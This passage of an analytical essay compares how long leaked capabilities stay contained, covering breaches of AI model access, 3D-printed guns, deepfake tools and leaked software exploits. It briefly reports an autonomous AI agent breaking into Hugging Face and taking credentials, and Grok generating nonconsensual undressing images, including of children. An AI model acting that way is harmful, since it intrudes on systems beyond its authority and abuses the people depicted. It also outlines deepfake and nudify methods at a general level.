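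In the best-known breach of 2026, outsiders gained use of a model but, as far as is known, not its weights. On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a small group in a private online forum got into the model through an outside contractor's computer system. Anthropic had meant to restrict the model to about 40 large technology firms, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*. In a statement reproduced by Fortune (2026), the company confirmed that it was "investigating a report claiming unauthorized access". The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reported that the company had found no sign of any effect on its core systems. Fortune, relying on Bloomberg, reported that the group had not used the model for attacks but still had access more than two weeks later.

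This was embarrassing because the model's whole release plan depended on restricted access. Still, Anthropic could shut these users out once it found them, which Meta could never do with LLaMA. Anthropic also accidentally published about 512,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool. That leak was as permanent as LLaMA's, but it apparently contained no model weights. Anthropic told 9to5Google that it was caused by human error in packaging a release.

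In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent system broke into Hugging Face and reached some internal datasets and credentials. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company reported no evidence of tampering with the public models on its site.

Model weights seem to have been among the losses at Fireworks AI, which runs and trains models for more than 10,000 business customers and suffered two breaches in October 2026. After investigating the first breach, the company disclosed that the intruders had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, as Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reported. Yang (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, a report on the Chinese news site DoNews, describes the incomplete models as unfinished model weights. The intruders mainly wanted login tokens, which criminals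 resell so that others can run AI models at the victim's expense. The breach probably did little to spread any dangerous capability, because the models affected were customers' half-trained ones and not a leading laboratory's flagship.

Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that the second Fireworks breach came through an outside cloud provider. Mythos was exposed through a contractor, Miqu through a customer and LLaMA probably through an approved researcher. A developer's own security level is therefore a poor guide to how long a file will stay contained once other organisations hold a copy. Developers can avoid handing over the file by giving partners access through a service, but the Mythos case shows that they must then monitor the partners' systems as well as their own.

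## 3D-printed guns

Someone who downloads the files for a 3D-printed gun still has to make the gun, whereas anyone with suitable hardware can run leaked model weights the day they download them. A 3D printer builds an object layer by layer from a digital design, and whether the object works as a gun depends on the design, the machine and the person running it. Printed guns therefore have two containment windows, one for the files and one for a practical weapon. The first closed within days of the files' publication in 2013. The second lasted about seven years and may still be open for some users.

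### The Liberator

On 5 May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas group run by the law student Cody Wilson, published the files for a mostly plastic pistol called the Liberator. The group counted more than 100,000 downloads in two days. TheGunMag, a gun-rights magazine, reported that Spain at first had the most downloads, followed by the United States, Brazil, Germany and the UK.

On 8 May the US State Department demanded that Wilson remove the Liberator and nine other sets of gun-part files. The department alleged that sharing them publicly broke export law, which restricts technical data about weapons, according to the law journal article *3-D Printing and Firearms Revisited*. Wilson complied, but people had already posted copies abroad, beyond the control of US authorities, ABA Journal reported. The files also appeared on BitTorrent, according to the Digital Trends article *3D-printed gun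 schematics surface on BitTorrent after takedown order*. LLaMA later spread through the same system. The Washington Times reported in 2016 that the gun files were still widely available.

The demand came three days too late to contain the Liberator, but it kept the best-known publisher of gun files from posting them, including any new designs, for five years.

Probably few people had a practical use for the Liberator. It fired a single shot, and Popular Science judged it a bad gun by any measure in *3D-Printed Gun Files Aren't Free Speech, Court Rules*. The printer that made it cost about 8,000 dollars. Nobody knows how many downloaders printed the gun, and because the files were free, the 100,000 downloads are better evidence of curiosity than of how many people could arm themselves.

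### The litigation

Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights organisation, sued the State Department for the right to publish. They asked for an injunction that would let them post files during the case, but a federal appeals court refused it by two votes to one in September 2016. One of the majority's reasons, according to Justia's summary of *Defense Distributed v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2016), was that files posted under an injunction would stay online for good even if the plaintiffs later lost, whereas refusing the injunction would only delay publication if they won.

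*The Right to Share Arms?*, a legal commentary, treats this as amusing because the Liberator files were already online and would remain there. That is a good objection about the Liberator, but it does not apply to files that Defense Distributed had yet to publish, which the court could still keep off the internet.

The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2018. On 10 July, according to Snopes (2018), Defense Distributed announced a settlement with the State Department that allowed it to publish the files. The company published them briefly, but New Jersey's attorney general threatened to sue, and by 31 July they were off the website again. From August to November the company mailed the files to customers on USB drives and memory cards. New Jersey then made it a crime to give such files to residents who had no gun manufacturer's licence.

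Other states challenged the federal government's part of the settlement. In March 2020 a judge stopped the government from taking the files off its list of controlled munitions, according to First Amendment Watch. An appeals court lifted that order in April 2021, according to Shooting Wire's *Ninth Circuit Vacates 3-D Printing Case Injunction, Tells Lower Court to Dismiss* (2021), which carried the winning side's press release. Defense Distributed had already resumed distributing files online in 2020. It now screens visitors and turns away foreigners, as well as unlicensed people in New Jersey.

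The remaining dispute is over whether the files count as speech. In February 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of Defense Distributed's case against New Jersey. It held that the First Amendment does not protect purely functional code, and that the company had not shown enough about how people use its files to claim that protection. In its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), Defense Distributed asks the Supreme Court to overturn this ruling. The company argues that code which conveys information is speech even if it also does something, and that judges should consider its function only when deciding whether the state may restrict it. New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November, according to the Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026).

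The answer will determine whom a state can punish for sharing gun files, but it will have little effect on who can get them. The company's own petition mentions millions of downloads, and anyone could have found the Liberator files throughout the litigation.

### From the file to a usable weapon

Printers had to become more common and affordable, and gun designs had to improve, before printed guns mattered much. The number of printers worldwide grew from an estimated 30,000 in 2012 to more than 3 million, and some models now cost a few hundred dollars, according to an industry estimate that Lieb (2026) quotes in *‘It’s not going to work’*, an Associated Press report. Better designs were needed because a gun that fires once and may break is of little use to most criminals.

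Regulated parts were a further obstacle, because many printed guns combine printed pieces with factory-made ones. *3D-Printed Firearms and Terrorism*, an analysis of far-right cases, points out that such guns are generally more reliable but can be harder to assemble in countries that ban the sale of gun parts. A better printer did not help users in those countries get the factory-made parts.

Finally, hobbyists became better organised. They formed online networks where they tested each other's designs, reported failures and published revisions, much as volunteers develop free software. One of the most influential was Deterrence Dispensed. Its founder, who used the name JStark1809, also designed the FGC-9, according to Small Arms Survey's *Understanding the 3D-printed Guns Movement*.

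The FGC-9 (the letters stand for "Fuck Gun Control") appeared in 2020. Its designer intended the semi-automatic weapon for people in countries with strict gun laws, where those laws had been most effective at keeping people unarmed. They could make it without buying any regulated gun parts, and he published thorough instructions. Earlier designs had some of these features, but the FGC-9 combined them.

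*Behind the Mask* (Basra, 2023) traced extremist messages that the designer had posted online. The designer died in 2021, too late for his death to affect the design's spread much.

The window for a practical printed gun was just under seven years, measured from the Liberator to the FGC-9, though a later end date is defensible. Two years after the FGC-9 came out, GNET (2022), a research network on extremism and technology, still concluded that printing was "not a shortcut to acquiring a gun", because it took considerable time and effort. But once one competent person makes printed guns for sale, the window has also closed for their customers, who don't need the skill to make one.

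### Evidence of use

In May 2022, British police stopped a car in Bradford and found a man transporting an FGC-9, as Basra recounts in The Conversation. He and two accomplices had been selling printed guns on the black market. In 2023 they became the first people in the UK convicted of trying to supply such weapons to other criminal groups, and received a combined 37 years in prison.

Attacks are rarer than seizures. In October 2019, before the FGC-9 existed, a far-right gunman in Halle, Germany, killed two people with homemade guns, some of which had printed parts. The guns jammed repeatedly. GNET counted nine cases since 2019 in which extremists had tried to make printed guns. The cases ranged from possessing the files to making guns and trying to use them. In the best-known American case, police think the killer of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive in 2024 probably used a printed gun.

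In Myanmar, rebels fighting the military government that seized power in 2021 have used printed guns. Nobody seems to have published reliable evidence of how many they used or what the guns achieved. Rebels who have no other gun may well accept a printed one, while a criminal in Texas would not bother to make one because conventional guns are easy to get there.

American police recovered about 1,600 privately made guns in crimes and submitted them to federal authorities in 2017, and nearly 27,500 in 2023, according to Lieb. The federal report counted printed guns together with other homemade guns, such as those assembled from kits, so these figures don't show how many were printed. Some of the seventeenfold rise may also come from police submitting more of the guns they find.

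In California, by contrast, police recovered 17% fewer untraceable "ghost guns" in crimes in 2025 than in the year before, and 37% fewer than in 2021, according to state figures in *Newsom Signs 10-Bill Gun Safety Package, Citing State's No. 1 Ranking* (2026). But *LEADING THE WAY* (2026), a statement from the gun-control group Everytown, lists several Californian seizures from 2026, including 27 finished or nearly finished printed guns and two printers found in an 18-year-old's bedroom in San Jose. Printed guns may be becoming more common while kit guns, which California restricted further in 2022, are declining faster. A list of seizures can't establish that, however, and the state's totals don't separate printed guns from kit guns.

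### Strict and loose gun laws

All nine of GNET's cases came from countries with relatively strict gun laws: Australia, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the UK. Printed guns probably do appeal most to people who can't get ordinary ones, but in some of these countries it is also a crime merely to possess the files. Someone with gun files on a laptop may become a police case there, while the same person would attract no attention in most of the United States. Any count based on arrests and discoveries will therefore overstate how concentrated printed guns are in countries with strict laws.

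Most adults in the United States can buy a factory-made gun, which is usually better than a printed one, so printed guns are mainly useful to people who would fail a background check or want a weapon without a serial number. Americans can also print small parts that turn an ordinary semi-automatic gun into a machine gun. Police in Modesto, California, recovered 105 conversion devices and one printed gun in a single investigation in July 2026. Converting guns is a separate capability from printing them, and it spreads most easily where semi-automatic guns are already common.

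Ammunition still limits the use of 3D-printed guns in countries with strict gun laws. A home printer can't produce a working cartridge, and in Britain people generally need a police certificate to buy ammunition for pistols and rifles. Most US states require no licence, so the same file is more useful to an American than to a Briton. The FGC-9 reduced this difference by avoiding regulated gun parts, but it still needs ammunition. Ammunition controls don't stop organised criminals who can smuggle cartridges, though such groups can often smuggle guns as well.

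### The laws of 2025 and 2026

Seventeen US states ban printed guns or require them to carry serial numbers. Six tightened their rules on printed or untraceable guns in 2026, according to News From The States. The newer laws cover the things needed to make a gun, as well as the gun and its maker.

| What the law controls | Example | When it applies | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | New Jersey's ban on giving them to unlicensed residents | Since 2018 | Copies already in circulation |
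| Gun parts | California's eligibility check for buyers of gun barrels | From July 2027 | Designs that avoid regulated parts |
| Printers | New York's requirement for blocking software | About 2029, if feasible | Printers sold before then |
| Printers | California's requirement for blocking software | After an industry standard exists | Printers sold before then |

The barrel check comes from a 2025 law (California Department of Justice, 2025). The printer laws are more novel. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's on 27 May 2026. It defines blocking technology as a system that checks every file and refuses to print a gun or an illegal gun part. *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (New York State Senate, 2026) requires a working group to meet within 90 days of the law taking effect and gives it a year to recommend standards. The state then has nine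 months to issue rules. The sales ban follows a year later (*Three-dimensional printers*, New York State Senate, 2026), so the whole process could take three years. If the working group finds the technology infeasible, the state doesn't have to issue rules until the group finds it feasible.

California's law, signed on 26 September 2026, is weaker still. An earlier draft would have banned sales of printers without blocking software from December 2029. According to CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026), the final version depends on ASTM International, a private standards body, publishing a standard. The state then has two years to issue guidance or rules. If there is no standard by July 2029, the state may stop checking for one. Existing machines are exempt, according to Morales's *California bill requiring 3D printers to block firearm printing becomes law* (2026).

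Julian Chultarsky, whose company develops software for searching 3D shapes, told Lieb that the technology is mature and ready to be used to recognise gun parts. Stevenson (2026), in *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement*, argues that it can never do this reliably, because many gun parts have the same shapes as harmless objects and designers can disguise the rest. Stevenson expects that ASTM will never publish a standard and that the law will never take effect. "Never" seems too strong, since a standard could accept some errors. But Chultarsky has a product to sell, and software that is good at finding similar shapes may not catch people who alter shapes on purpose.

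False alarms may be the harder problem. As a hypothetical example, if one print job in 10,000 were a gun part, and the software caught 90% of gun parts but wrongly blocked 1% of everything else, then out of 10,000 jobs it would block about 100 harmless objects and, on average, 0.9 gun parts. More than 99% of the blocked jobs would be harmless. A looser filter would annoy fewer people but be easier to evade.

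Critics also doubt that people who print guns illegally would comply. In *Print Blocking is Anti-Consumer* (2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, points out that unlicensed gun printing is already illegal in the states proposing these laws, so offenders would readily bypass the software. In *3D Printer Surveillance*, Schneier compares the idea to copy protection, which tries to stop a general-purpose computer from doing one particular thing. The EFF also worries about privacy if printers send designs elsewhere for checking, and about manufacturers using the rules to lock customers in. Even the head of the Association of 3D Printing, which supports both laws, told Lieb that "it's not going to work".

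Supporters reply that a block would make existing bans harder to ignore, especially for children and convicted felons who can't legally buy a gun. This is reasonable for casual users, since a teenager who tries a downloaded file on a new printer in 2030 might well give up when the printer blocks it. The young man in San Jose, who had 27 guns and two printers, seems less likely to have given up.

The printer laws are a very late attempt at containment. New York's sales ban would begin about sixteen years after the Liberator and nine after the FGC-9, with millions of unrestricted printers already in use. If the ban works at all, it will delay new and unskilled users, for whom the capability is still partly contained. The controls on barrels and ammunition are more plausible as containment, because some makers still need to buy these items.

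## Face-swapping

Printed guns took about seven years to become practical, partly because every user has to build one. Face-swapped videos and the software that makes them are just files, so one programmer can give the whole capability to anyone with a suitable computer. One did so about ten weeks after face-swapping first gained a following on the internet.

Face-swapping software replaces the face in a photograph or video with someone else's, while keeping the original pose, expression and lighting. People call the results deepfakes, after the Reddit user who popularised them in late 2017. From the start, people used the technique mainly to put women's faces into pornography without their consent.

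### From Face2Face to FakeApp

Researchers had been swapping faces for years, but it took a lot of manual work. In one early system, the user had to mark facial features and the hairline by hand, according to the survey *Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

Face2Face, a 2016 system, automated a related task. It let someone with an ordinary webcam control the expressions of a person in a YouTube video in real time. The software built a three-dimensional model of the target's face from the footage, tracked both faces, and transferred the user's expression to the model. It then filled in the mouth with the best match from the target's video, as Thies, Zollhöfer and colleagues explain in *Face2Face* (2020), the online version of their paper.

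Leading laboratories tended to keep such code private. In IEEE Spectrum's *World’s First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web*, the forensics researcher Siwei Lyu said the code was too dangerous to release: "We never publish any of our code." This contained the laboratories' own tools but could not stop a hobbyist from building a simpler one.

The hobbyist's method uses an encoder, a neural network that compresses a picture of a face into a list of numbers, and two decoders, which turn such numbers back into a face. Suppose the user wants to put Anna's face on Beth's body. During training the encoder sees pictures of both women, while one decoder learns to rebuild only Anna and the other only Beth. Because both decoders rely on the same encoder, its numbers come to describe things that the two faces share, such as pose and expression, and each decoder supplies the identity.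 The user then passes a picture of Beth, x, through the encoder E and Anna's decoder D:

swapped face = D(E(x))

The result has Anna's face and Beth's expression. Li and colleagues point out that the user has to train the system again for every new pair of people. In 2017, training took programming skill, a powerful graphics processor and a large collection of pictures, so celebrities were the easiest targets.

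According to *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019), the Reddit user "deepfakes" opened a forum of the same name on 2 November 2017. He had used free software libraries and pictures from Google and YouTube to swap faces. Motherboard, Vice's technology site, reported on him on 11 December. Another Reddit user then released FakeApp, which let people who could not program use his method. DW's *Reddit bans "deepfake" porn* dates the release to early January 2018 and Vice to the middle of that month, so it came nine to eleven weeks after the forum opened.

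The forum then grew about sixfold, from about 15,000 members on 25 January, when The Next Web (2018) covered it, to nearly 90,000 on 7 February. Many members probably only watched, and some of the growth must have come from press coverage, including a second Motherboard article on 24 January. But Motherboard's first article, in December, had not produced comparable growth.

Reddit closed the forum on 7 February, 97 days after it opened and 58 days after Motherboard's first report. Discord, Gfycat, Pornhub and Twitter had banned such videos during the previous week. Vice's *Reddit Just Shut Down the Deepfakes Subreddit* (2018) found that members had already moved to other sites and that the tools were still easy to find. Reddit left up r/FakeApp, a forum about the program, because it contained no pornography.

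### From hundreds of pictures to one

After FakeApp came out, users still needed a good computer, many pictures and patience. Online services removed the need for a good computer. Ajder and colleagues found that by mid-2019 a customer could upload 250 photographs of someone to one such service and receive a video two days later, and that prices for these services started at $2.99.

Better methods then removed the need for a large collection of pictures. SimSwap, for example, uses a pretrained face-recognition network to turn a picture of Anna into a numerical description of her identity, and a second network uses this description to redraw Beth's face. The same model works for any two people, so the user does not have to train anything. In the first months of the pandemic, a writer for Lawfare used a phone app and one selfie to turn himself into the comedian Seth Meyers.

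DeepNude, which appeared on 23 June 2019, took a photograph of a clothed woman and replaced the clothes with a generated naked body in about 30 seconds, without swapping faces. It did not work on men because its developers had trained it only on pictures of women. Motherboard wrote about it on 27 June, and heavy traffic took DeepNude's website down within a day. The developers then withdrew it, saying that the world was not ready. By their own figures, it had 95,464 active users that month.

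The withdrawal came too late to stop the program from spreading. Other people repackaged it and shared it through code repositories and torrents, and two new websites advertised an improved version for as little as a dollar a picture. The developers sold the business to an anonymous buyer in July for $30,000.

Later services needed only a web browser. In 2021 one site let users put anyone's photograph into a pornographic video. It went offline a day after MIT Technology Review exposed it, but had received an estimated 6.7 million visits in the previous month, according to Input's *Activists deplatformed a deepfake porn app, but others remain*. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) cites a figure from the research company Graphika that 34 "nudify" services, which do what DeepNude did, had a combined 24 million visitors a month by September 2023.

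The containment window therefore depends heavily on the user. It was about ten weeks for someone with a gaming computer but no programming skill, and nearly 20 months for someone who had one photograph and wanted a fake nude in under a minute. None of these later steps required a leak, because each developer started from published methods and wanted customers or attention.

### What the counts measure

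The best-known count comes from Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that sold deepfake detection. In June and July 2019, its researchers searched Google for dedicated deepfake pornography sites and checked the ten most popular ordinary pornography sites, YouTube channels and other video sites. They found 14,678 deepfake videos, up 84% from 7,964 in December 2018. Of these, 96% were pornographic, and all the subjects of the videos on the five largest dedicated sites were women.

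The 96% figure comes from a count of deepfakes that people had labelled as such on the open, mostly English-speaking web. The count would exclude a political fake that its maker passed off as real, or a picture that teenagers shared in a private chat. The figure is therefore good evidence about what hobbyists published, but weaker evidence about all deepfakes.

A more recent study, *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), counted models that generate pictures of a particular real person, instead of counting videos. People make these models by fine-tuning a free image generator, such as Stable Diffusion, on pictures of that person. With low-rank adaptation, they train only a small add-on and leave the original model unchanged, so 20 pictures, 15 minutes and a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory can be enough.

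The researchers collected every model that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. By the end of 2024 there were 34,439, which had been downloaded almost 15 million times since November 2022. The researchers also labelled a separate sample of 15,349 models from Civitai and Hugging Face by hand, and found 2,083 aimed at identifiable people, of whom 96% were women. Some models tagged "Celebrity" were of little-known people, including someone with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

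The researchers did not generate any pictures, for ethical reasons, so the number of sexual images that people made with these models is unknown. Only 14.5% of the Civitai models were tagged "sexy" and 0.2% "nude", but the site banned sexual depictions of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to avoid those tags. One user had uploaded 975 of the models, while about half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared only one.

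Figures on victims are much less complete. A 2026 report cited by Ding and colleagues counted nearly 90 schools and 600 students affected worldwide. In a survey quoted by Hawkins and colleagues, 15% of American high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school. The United States has more than 20,000 high schools, so the report's count must miss nearly all cases.

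Fraud is even harder to measure. In March 2019 a British energy firm sent $243,000 to criminals after a phone call from someone who sounded like the head of its parent company. The firm's insurer blamed a cloned voice, but nobody released a recording. In early 2024 the engineering company Arup lost about $25 million after an employee in Hong Kong joined a video call with deepfakes of colleagues. One loss that size can dominate a yearly total, so the amount stolen is a poor guide to how often criminals use the technique.

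### Why the warnings were about elections

Journalists knew from the first day that people were using deepfakes for sexual abuse, yet many treated this as a sign of a larger danger to come. On 30 January 2018, Engadget (2018) called the Reddit videos "another potential fake news threat". *Deep Fakes*, an early law review article, has a subtitle about privacy, democracy and national security. Panels of the US Congress also discussed whether faked scandals could undermine democracy.

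The first people to use face-swapping made sexual fakes, although the fear had been of political ones. That fear was natural after the arguments over false news in the 2016 US election, and one successful fake on the eve of a vote could affect millions of people. The face swaps of 2019 were not very convincing, as a political fake has to be, but a sexual fake can humiliate its victim even if everyone knows it is false. Siddharth Garg, a researcher at New York University, told IEEE Spectrum that viewers of pornography willingly suspend their disbelief.

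Political deceivers also had easier methods. In May 2019 someone slowed down a video of Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, so that she sounded drunk. The edit needed no AI, and the video had 6.3 million views by the end of July. Mere suspicion of a deepfake could also do harm. In Gabon, rumours that the president's New Year's address was a deepfake fed the unrest before an attempted coup, although forensic analysts found no sign of manipulation.

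The two kinds of harm have always partly overlapped. In 2024 the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, found tens of thousands of sexual deepfakes of 26 members of Congress, 25 of them women.

### What could have been done in the first months

For three to five weeks between Motherboard's first article and the release of FakeApp, making a deepfake still took some skill. Reddit could have closed the forum then, when it had far fewer members. Closing it might have delayed FakeApp by separating its programmer from his audience, but would probably not have prevented it, since the method was simple, the libraries were free and only one volunteer had to write the program. Reddit also had little reason to see the forum as something new. For years it had tolerated r/CelebFakes, where users posted Photoshopped nudes of celebrities, and it didn't close that forum until the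 day it closed r/deepfakes.

Code-sharing sites were another possible chokepoint. The original code went onto GitHub, where volunteers improved it, and by 2019 eight projects there supplied the software for most amateur deepfakes. If GitHub had refused to host these projects, they would have moved to other sites, but they would probably have had fewer contributors and improved more slowly.

The bigger missed opportunity was probably in adapting to the software's spread. Lawmakers could have extended existing laws on intimate images to cover fakes, and required websites to remove such images when a victim complained. Neither measure depended on containing the software, and a website can delete an image without knowing how someone made it.

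### The law catches up

Virginia was among the first states to act. Its extended law on intimate images took effect on 1 July 2019, eight days after DeepNude appeared. Texas followed in September with a law that covered only election deepfakes, and did not cover sexual deepfakes until 2023. California passed laws on both in October 2019.

| Date | Event | Time since r/deepfakes opened | What changed |
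|---|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | FakeApp | 9–11 weeks | Users no longer had to program |
| 7 February 2018 | Reddit ban | 14 weeks | The largest forum closed |
| 23 June 2019 | DeepNude | Nearly 20 months | One photograph and 30 seconds were enough |
| 1 July 2019 | Virginia's law | 20 months | Sharing a fake nude could be a crime |
| May 2025 | Take It Down Act signed | 7½ years | Sharing one became a federal crime |
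| Late December 2025 | Grok's images | Just over 8 years | Users could request and publish an image in one post |
| May 2026 | Federal removal duty | 8½ years | Platforms had 48 hours to act |

The Take It Down Act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images without consent, whether real or computer-generated. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a victim's request. The duty includes copies, according to Federal Trade Commission guidance reproduced in Hays Post's *FTC* (2026). This should help victims who find the image quickly, but it doesn't restrict the tools that make fake ones, and two days is a long time for an image circulating in a school. In June 2026 the Justice Department seized websites that published deepfake nudes, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women*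 (2026).

State laws mostly punish individuals. Ding and colleagues read 63 of them, from 44 states, and found that only five explicitly addressed technology companies. In May 2026, Minnesota added a stricter law that forbids anyone who controls a website or app from letting people use it to nudify images. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in July to block the law. In Techdirt, Mike Masnick condemned nudify apps but argued that the law was so broad that it clearly violated the First Amendment.

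### Grok

In late December 2025, users of the social network X discovered that Grok, xAI's chatbot, would undress people in photographs. They replied to a woman's picture with a request such as "put a bikini on her", and Grok posted the altered image publicly underneath. Some of the pictures showed children. Bloomberg reported a rate of more than 6,700 images an hour. At that rate, Grok would produce as many images in just over two hours as the number of deepfake videos Deeptrace found on the web in 2019, although many of Grok's images were less explicit.

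Fake nudes already existed by then, but Grok spared people from having to find a nudify service, pay for it and post the result themselves, and it was built into a network with hundreds of millions of users. The chance to contain the capability had passed years earlier, yet making it easier to use still caused a surge in abuse.

Unlike the developers of DeepNude, xAI still controlled its software. Grok was a closed model, and the company could have blocked such requests at any time. On 9 January 2026 X began accepting image requests to the chatbot only from paying subscribers, but journalists found that anyone could still make the images through Grok's website and app. NBC News reported in April that Apple had threatened to remove Grok from its App Store over the images. According to Techdirt, by July police had arrested several people for using Grok to make sexual images of children, in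 some cases after reports from X. Victims were also suing xAI, which was itself suing one of its users.

### Whether control still works after the spread

Nobody can delete face-swapping software from every computer that has it. Controls on apps, hosting and payment are meant only to keep the tools away from people who would not look very hard for them.

Regulators have many ways to act against nudify services, because the services rely on ordinary companies. The publication Indicator examined 85 nudify websites and found that Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62, while 53 let customers sign in with a Google account. In 2026 the Tech Transparency Project found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress women in photographs. Together the apps had 705 million downloads, though some users presumably wanted them for other purposes. Both companies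 removed dozens of the apps after press coverage.

Evidence on what such removals achieve is mixed. Before Reddit banned it, r/deepfakes had nearly 90,000 members. About 17 months later, Ajder and colleagues counted 95,791 members across 13 other forums. That total counts some people more than once and leaves out seven forums that did not disclose their numbers. The audience seems to have grown far more slowly after the ban than in the weeks before, perhaps partly because of it. But the makers kept working, and the number of videos nearly doubled in the first half of 2019.

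Many of them had moved to MrDeepFakes, a site that eventually had more than 650,000 users. The site survived seven years of criticism but shut down for good in May 2025, after a company that provided an essential service cut it off and it lost its data. Its users were still free to go elsewhere.

After Civitai banned models of real people in April 2025, users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. Hawkins and colleagues had counted 34,439 such models a few months earlier, so a rough estimate is that one in seven reappeared there. The rest became harder to find, although anyone who had downloaded a model could keep using it, and some may have reappeared on sites that nobody checked.

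These controls therefore plausibly still work on casual users, but it is doubtful that they work on committed ones. There is no count of victims before and after any of these closures. Casual users matter a great deal because many are schoolchildren who have a phone and a classmate's photograph but would never fine-tune a model. In 2025, 47 state attorneys general asked search engines to steer people away from nudify tools and payment companies to stop serving the tools' sellers. Some sellers already take cryptocurrency, so if payment companies cut them off, they could keep their most determined customers but would probably lose many of the others.

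## Leaked exploits and the race to patch

Nobody can recall a leaked exploit, but defenders can make every copy useless by fixing the flaw it relies on. The exploit then fails against each computer whose owner has installed the fix.

A software flaw therefore has two containment windows, the period when the flaw is secret and the patch gap. During the patch gap, anyone can study the fix to learn what was wrong, but they still need the skill and time to turn that knowledge into a working exploit.

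### While the flaw is secret

The zero-days in RAND's collection stayed secret for an average of 6.9 years. Federal Times reported that the exploits took a median of only 22 days to build. A few weeks of work could therefore give a government an attack that it might use for years.

In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Brown of Exodus, a company that sells exploits, gave a shorter average life than RAND did, closer to one year, with a range from one month to three years. He also said that the security industry had grown every year and that fixes and disclosures had become much more common. RAND's data went back to 2002, so its average may have been too long for a flaw found in 2017. RAND warned that its results apply only to similar collections of exploits.

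Herr, Ablon and colleagues (2017) noted in *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* that there was little public research on how often people rediscover a flaw. In the same year, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied more than 4,300 flaws in browsers, phones and other widely used software. They estimated that 15% to 20% had at least two independent discoverers within a year, compared with RAND's figure of about 6%. Their data came from the public records of companies that invite outsiders to hunt for flaws, often for a reward, while RAND's came from a private stockpile. A flaw probably stays secret for less time if many people are searching the same software.

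A rival may also find a flaw, or get hold of an exploit, and keep quiet. In 2019, the security company Symantec found that Buckeye, a hacking group that researchers link to China, had been using a version of an NSA tool since March 2016. An anonymous group called the Shadow Brokers first posted the tool online in April 2017. The NSA had therefore failed to keep the tool from at least one foreign adversary about a year before it became public.

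Symantec did not know how Buckeye got the tool. Buckeye's version differed from the leaked one, so Symantec thought the group might have rebuilt the tool after recording an NSA attack on a network the group was watching. If so, the NSA exposed the capability by using it, without any theft. Buckeye also used a second Windows flaw, which Microsoft learned about only when Symantec reported it in September 2018.

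### EternalBlue

The most damaging tool the Shadow Brokers posted was EternalBlue, an exploit for the part of Windows that shares files over a network. The Washington Post reported that the NSA had used it for more than five years and warned Microsoft after learning of the theft. Microsoft released a patch a month before the leak.

| Date in 2017 | Event | Days after the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March | Microsoft publishes the patch | 0 |
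| 14 April | The Shadow Brokers post EternalBlue | 31 |
| 12 May | WannaCry | 59 |
| 27 June | NotPetya | 105 |

WannaCry was ransomware, a program that encrypts files and demands payment to restore them. It used EternalBlue to copy itself between computers without anyone clicking on anything, and reached more than 200,000 machines in about 150 countries. Its spread slowed sharply when the British researcher Marcus Hutchins registered a web address that the program checked before it ran.

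According to the security company Kaspersky, about 98% of the infected computers ran Windows 7, whose users could have installed the patch in March. Microsoft released a public patch for Windows XP and other affected systems it no longer supported only after the outbreak began, but that delay explains little of the damage.

Many organisations hadn't installed the patch because an update can break other software, and a hospital can't easily restart a scanner in the middle of the day. Some had also lost track of which machines they owned. England's National Audit Office found that the health service's central IT body had told hospitals in March and April to install the patch, but that the health department had no formal way to check whether they had. WannaCry disrupted at least 81 of 236 hospital trusts.

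Some kinds of equipment receive fixes much less often than others. A separate RAND study found that mobile phone makers issued minor software updates every 20 days on average, compared with every 178 days for industrial control systems.

NotPetya did more harm than WannaCry, although companies had had six more weeks to patch and had seen what WannaCry did. It began in Ukraine with a tampered update to a popular accounting program, and the White House later put the worldwide damage at about $10 billion. Besides using EternalBlue, NotPetya collected passwords from infected computers and used them to enter patched ones, so a company with a few unpatched machines could lose its whole network.

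Nobody seems to have launched a mass attack by reverse-engineering Microsoft's patch in the 31 days between its release and the leak. WannaCry came 28 days after a working exploit became free to download. As with phf in 1996, the release of a tool appears to have mattered more than the disclosure of the flaw.

### The iPhone kits

The Shadow Brokers released their tools to everyone at once, but a set of iPhone exploits called Coruna spread more slowly, from one group to another. Google's threat researchers described Coruna in March 2026 and counted 23 exploits in it, covering iPhone software released between September 2019 and December 2023. They first saw parts of it in February 2025, in the hands of a surveillance company's customer. Suspected Russian spies used it against Ukrainians that summer, and by the end of the year criminals operating from China were using it on fake financial websites.

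Within about ten months, a tool for spying on selected people was being used to rob strangers. Google did not know how the tool had changed hands, but suspected a market in second-hand exploits. By then the tool no longer worked on up-to-date iPhones, which may be why someone was willing to part with it.

A second kit, DarkSword, worked on much newer software, and Google found several spying operations that had used it since November 2025. Days after Google published its findings in March 2026, someone posted a version of the kit on GitHub. Apple had already fixed the flaws, so the people at risk from the leak were those who hadn't updated, as with EternalBlue.

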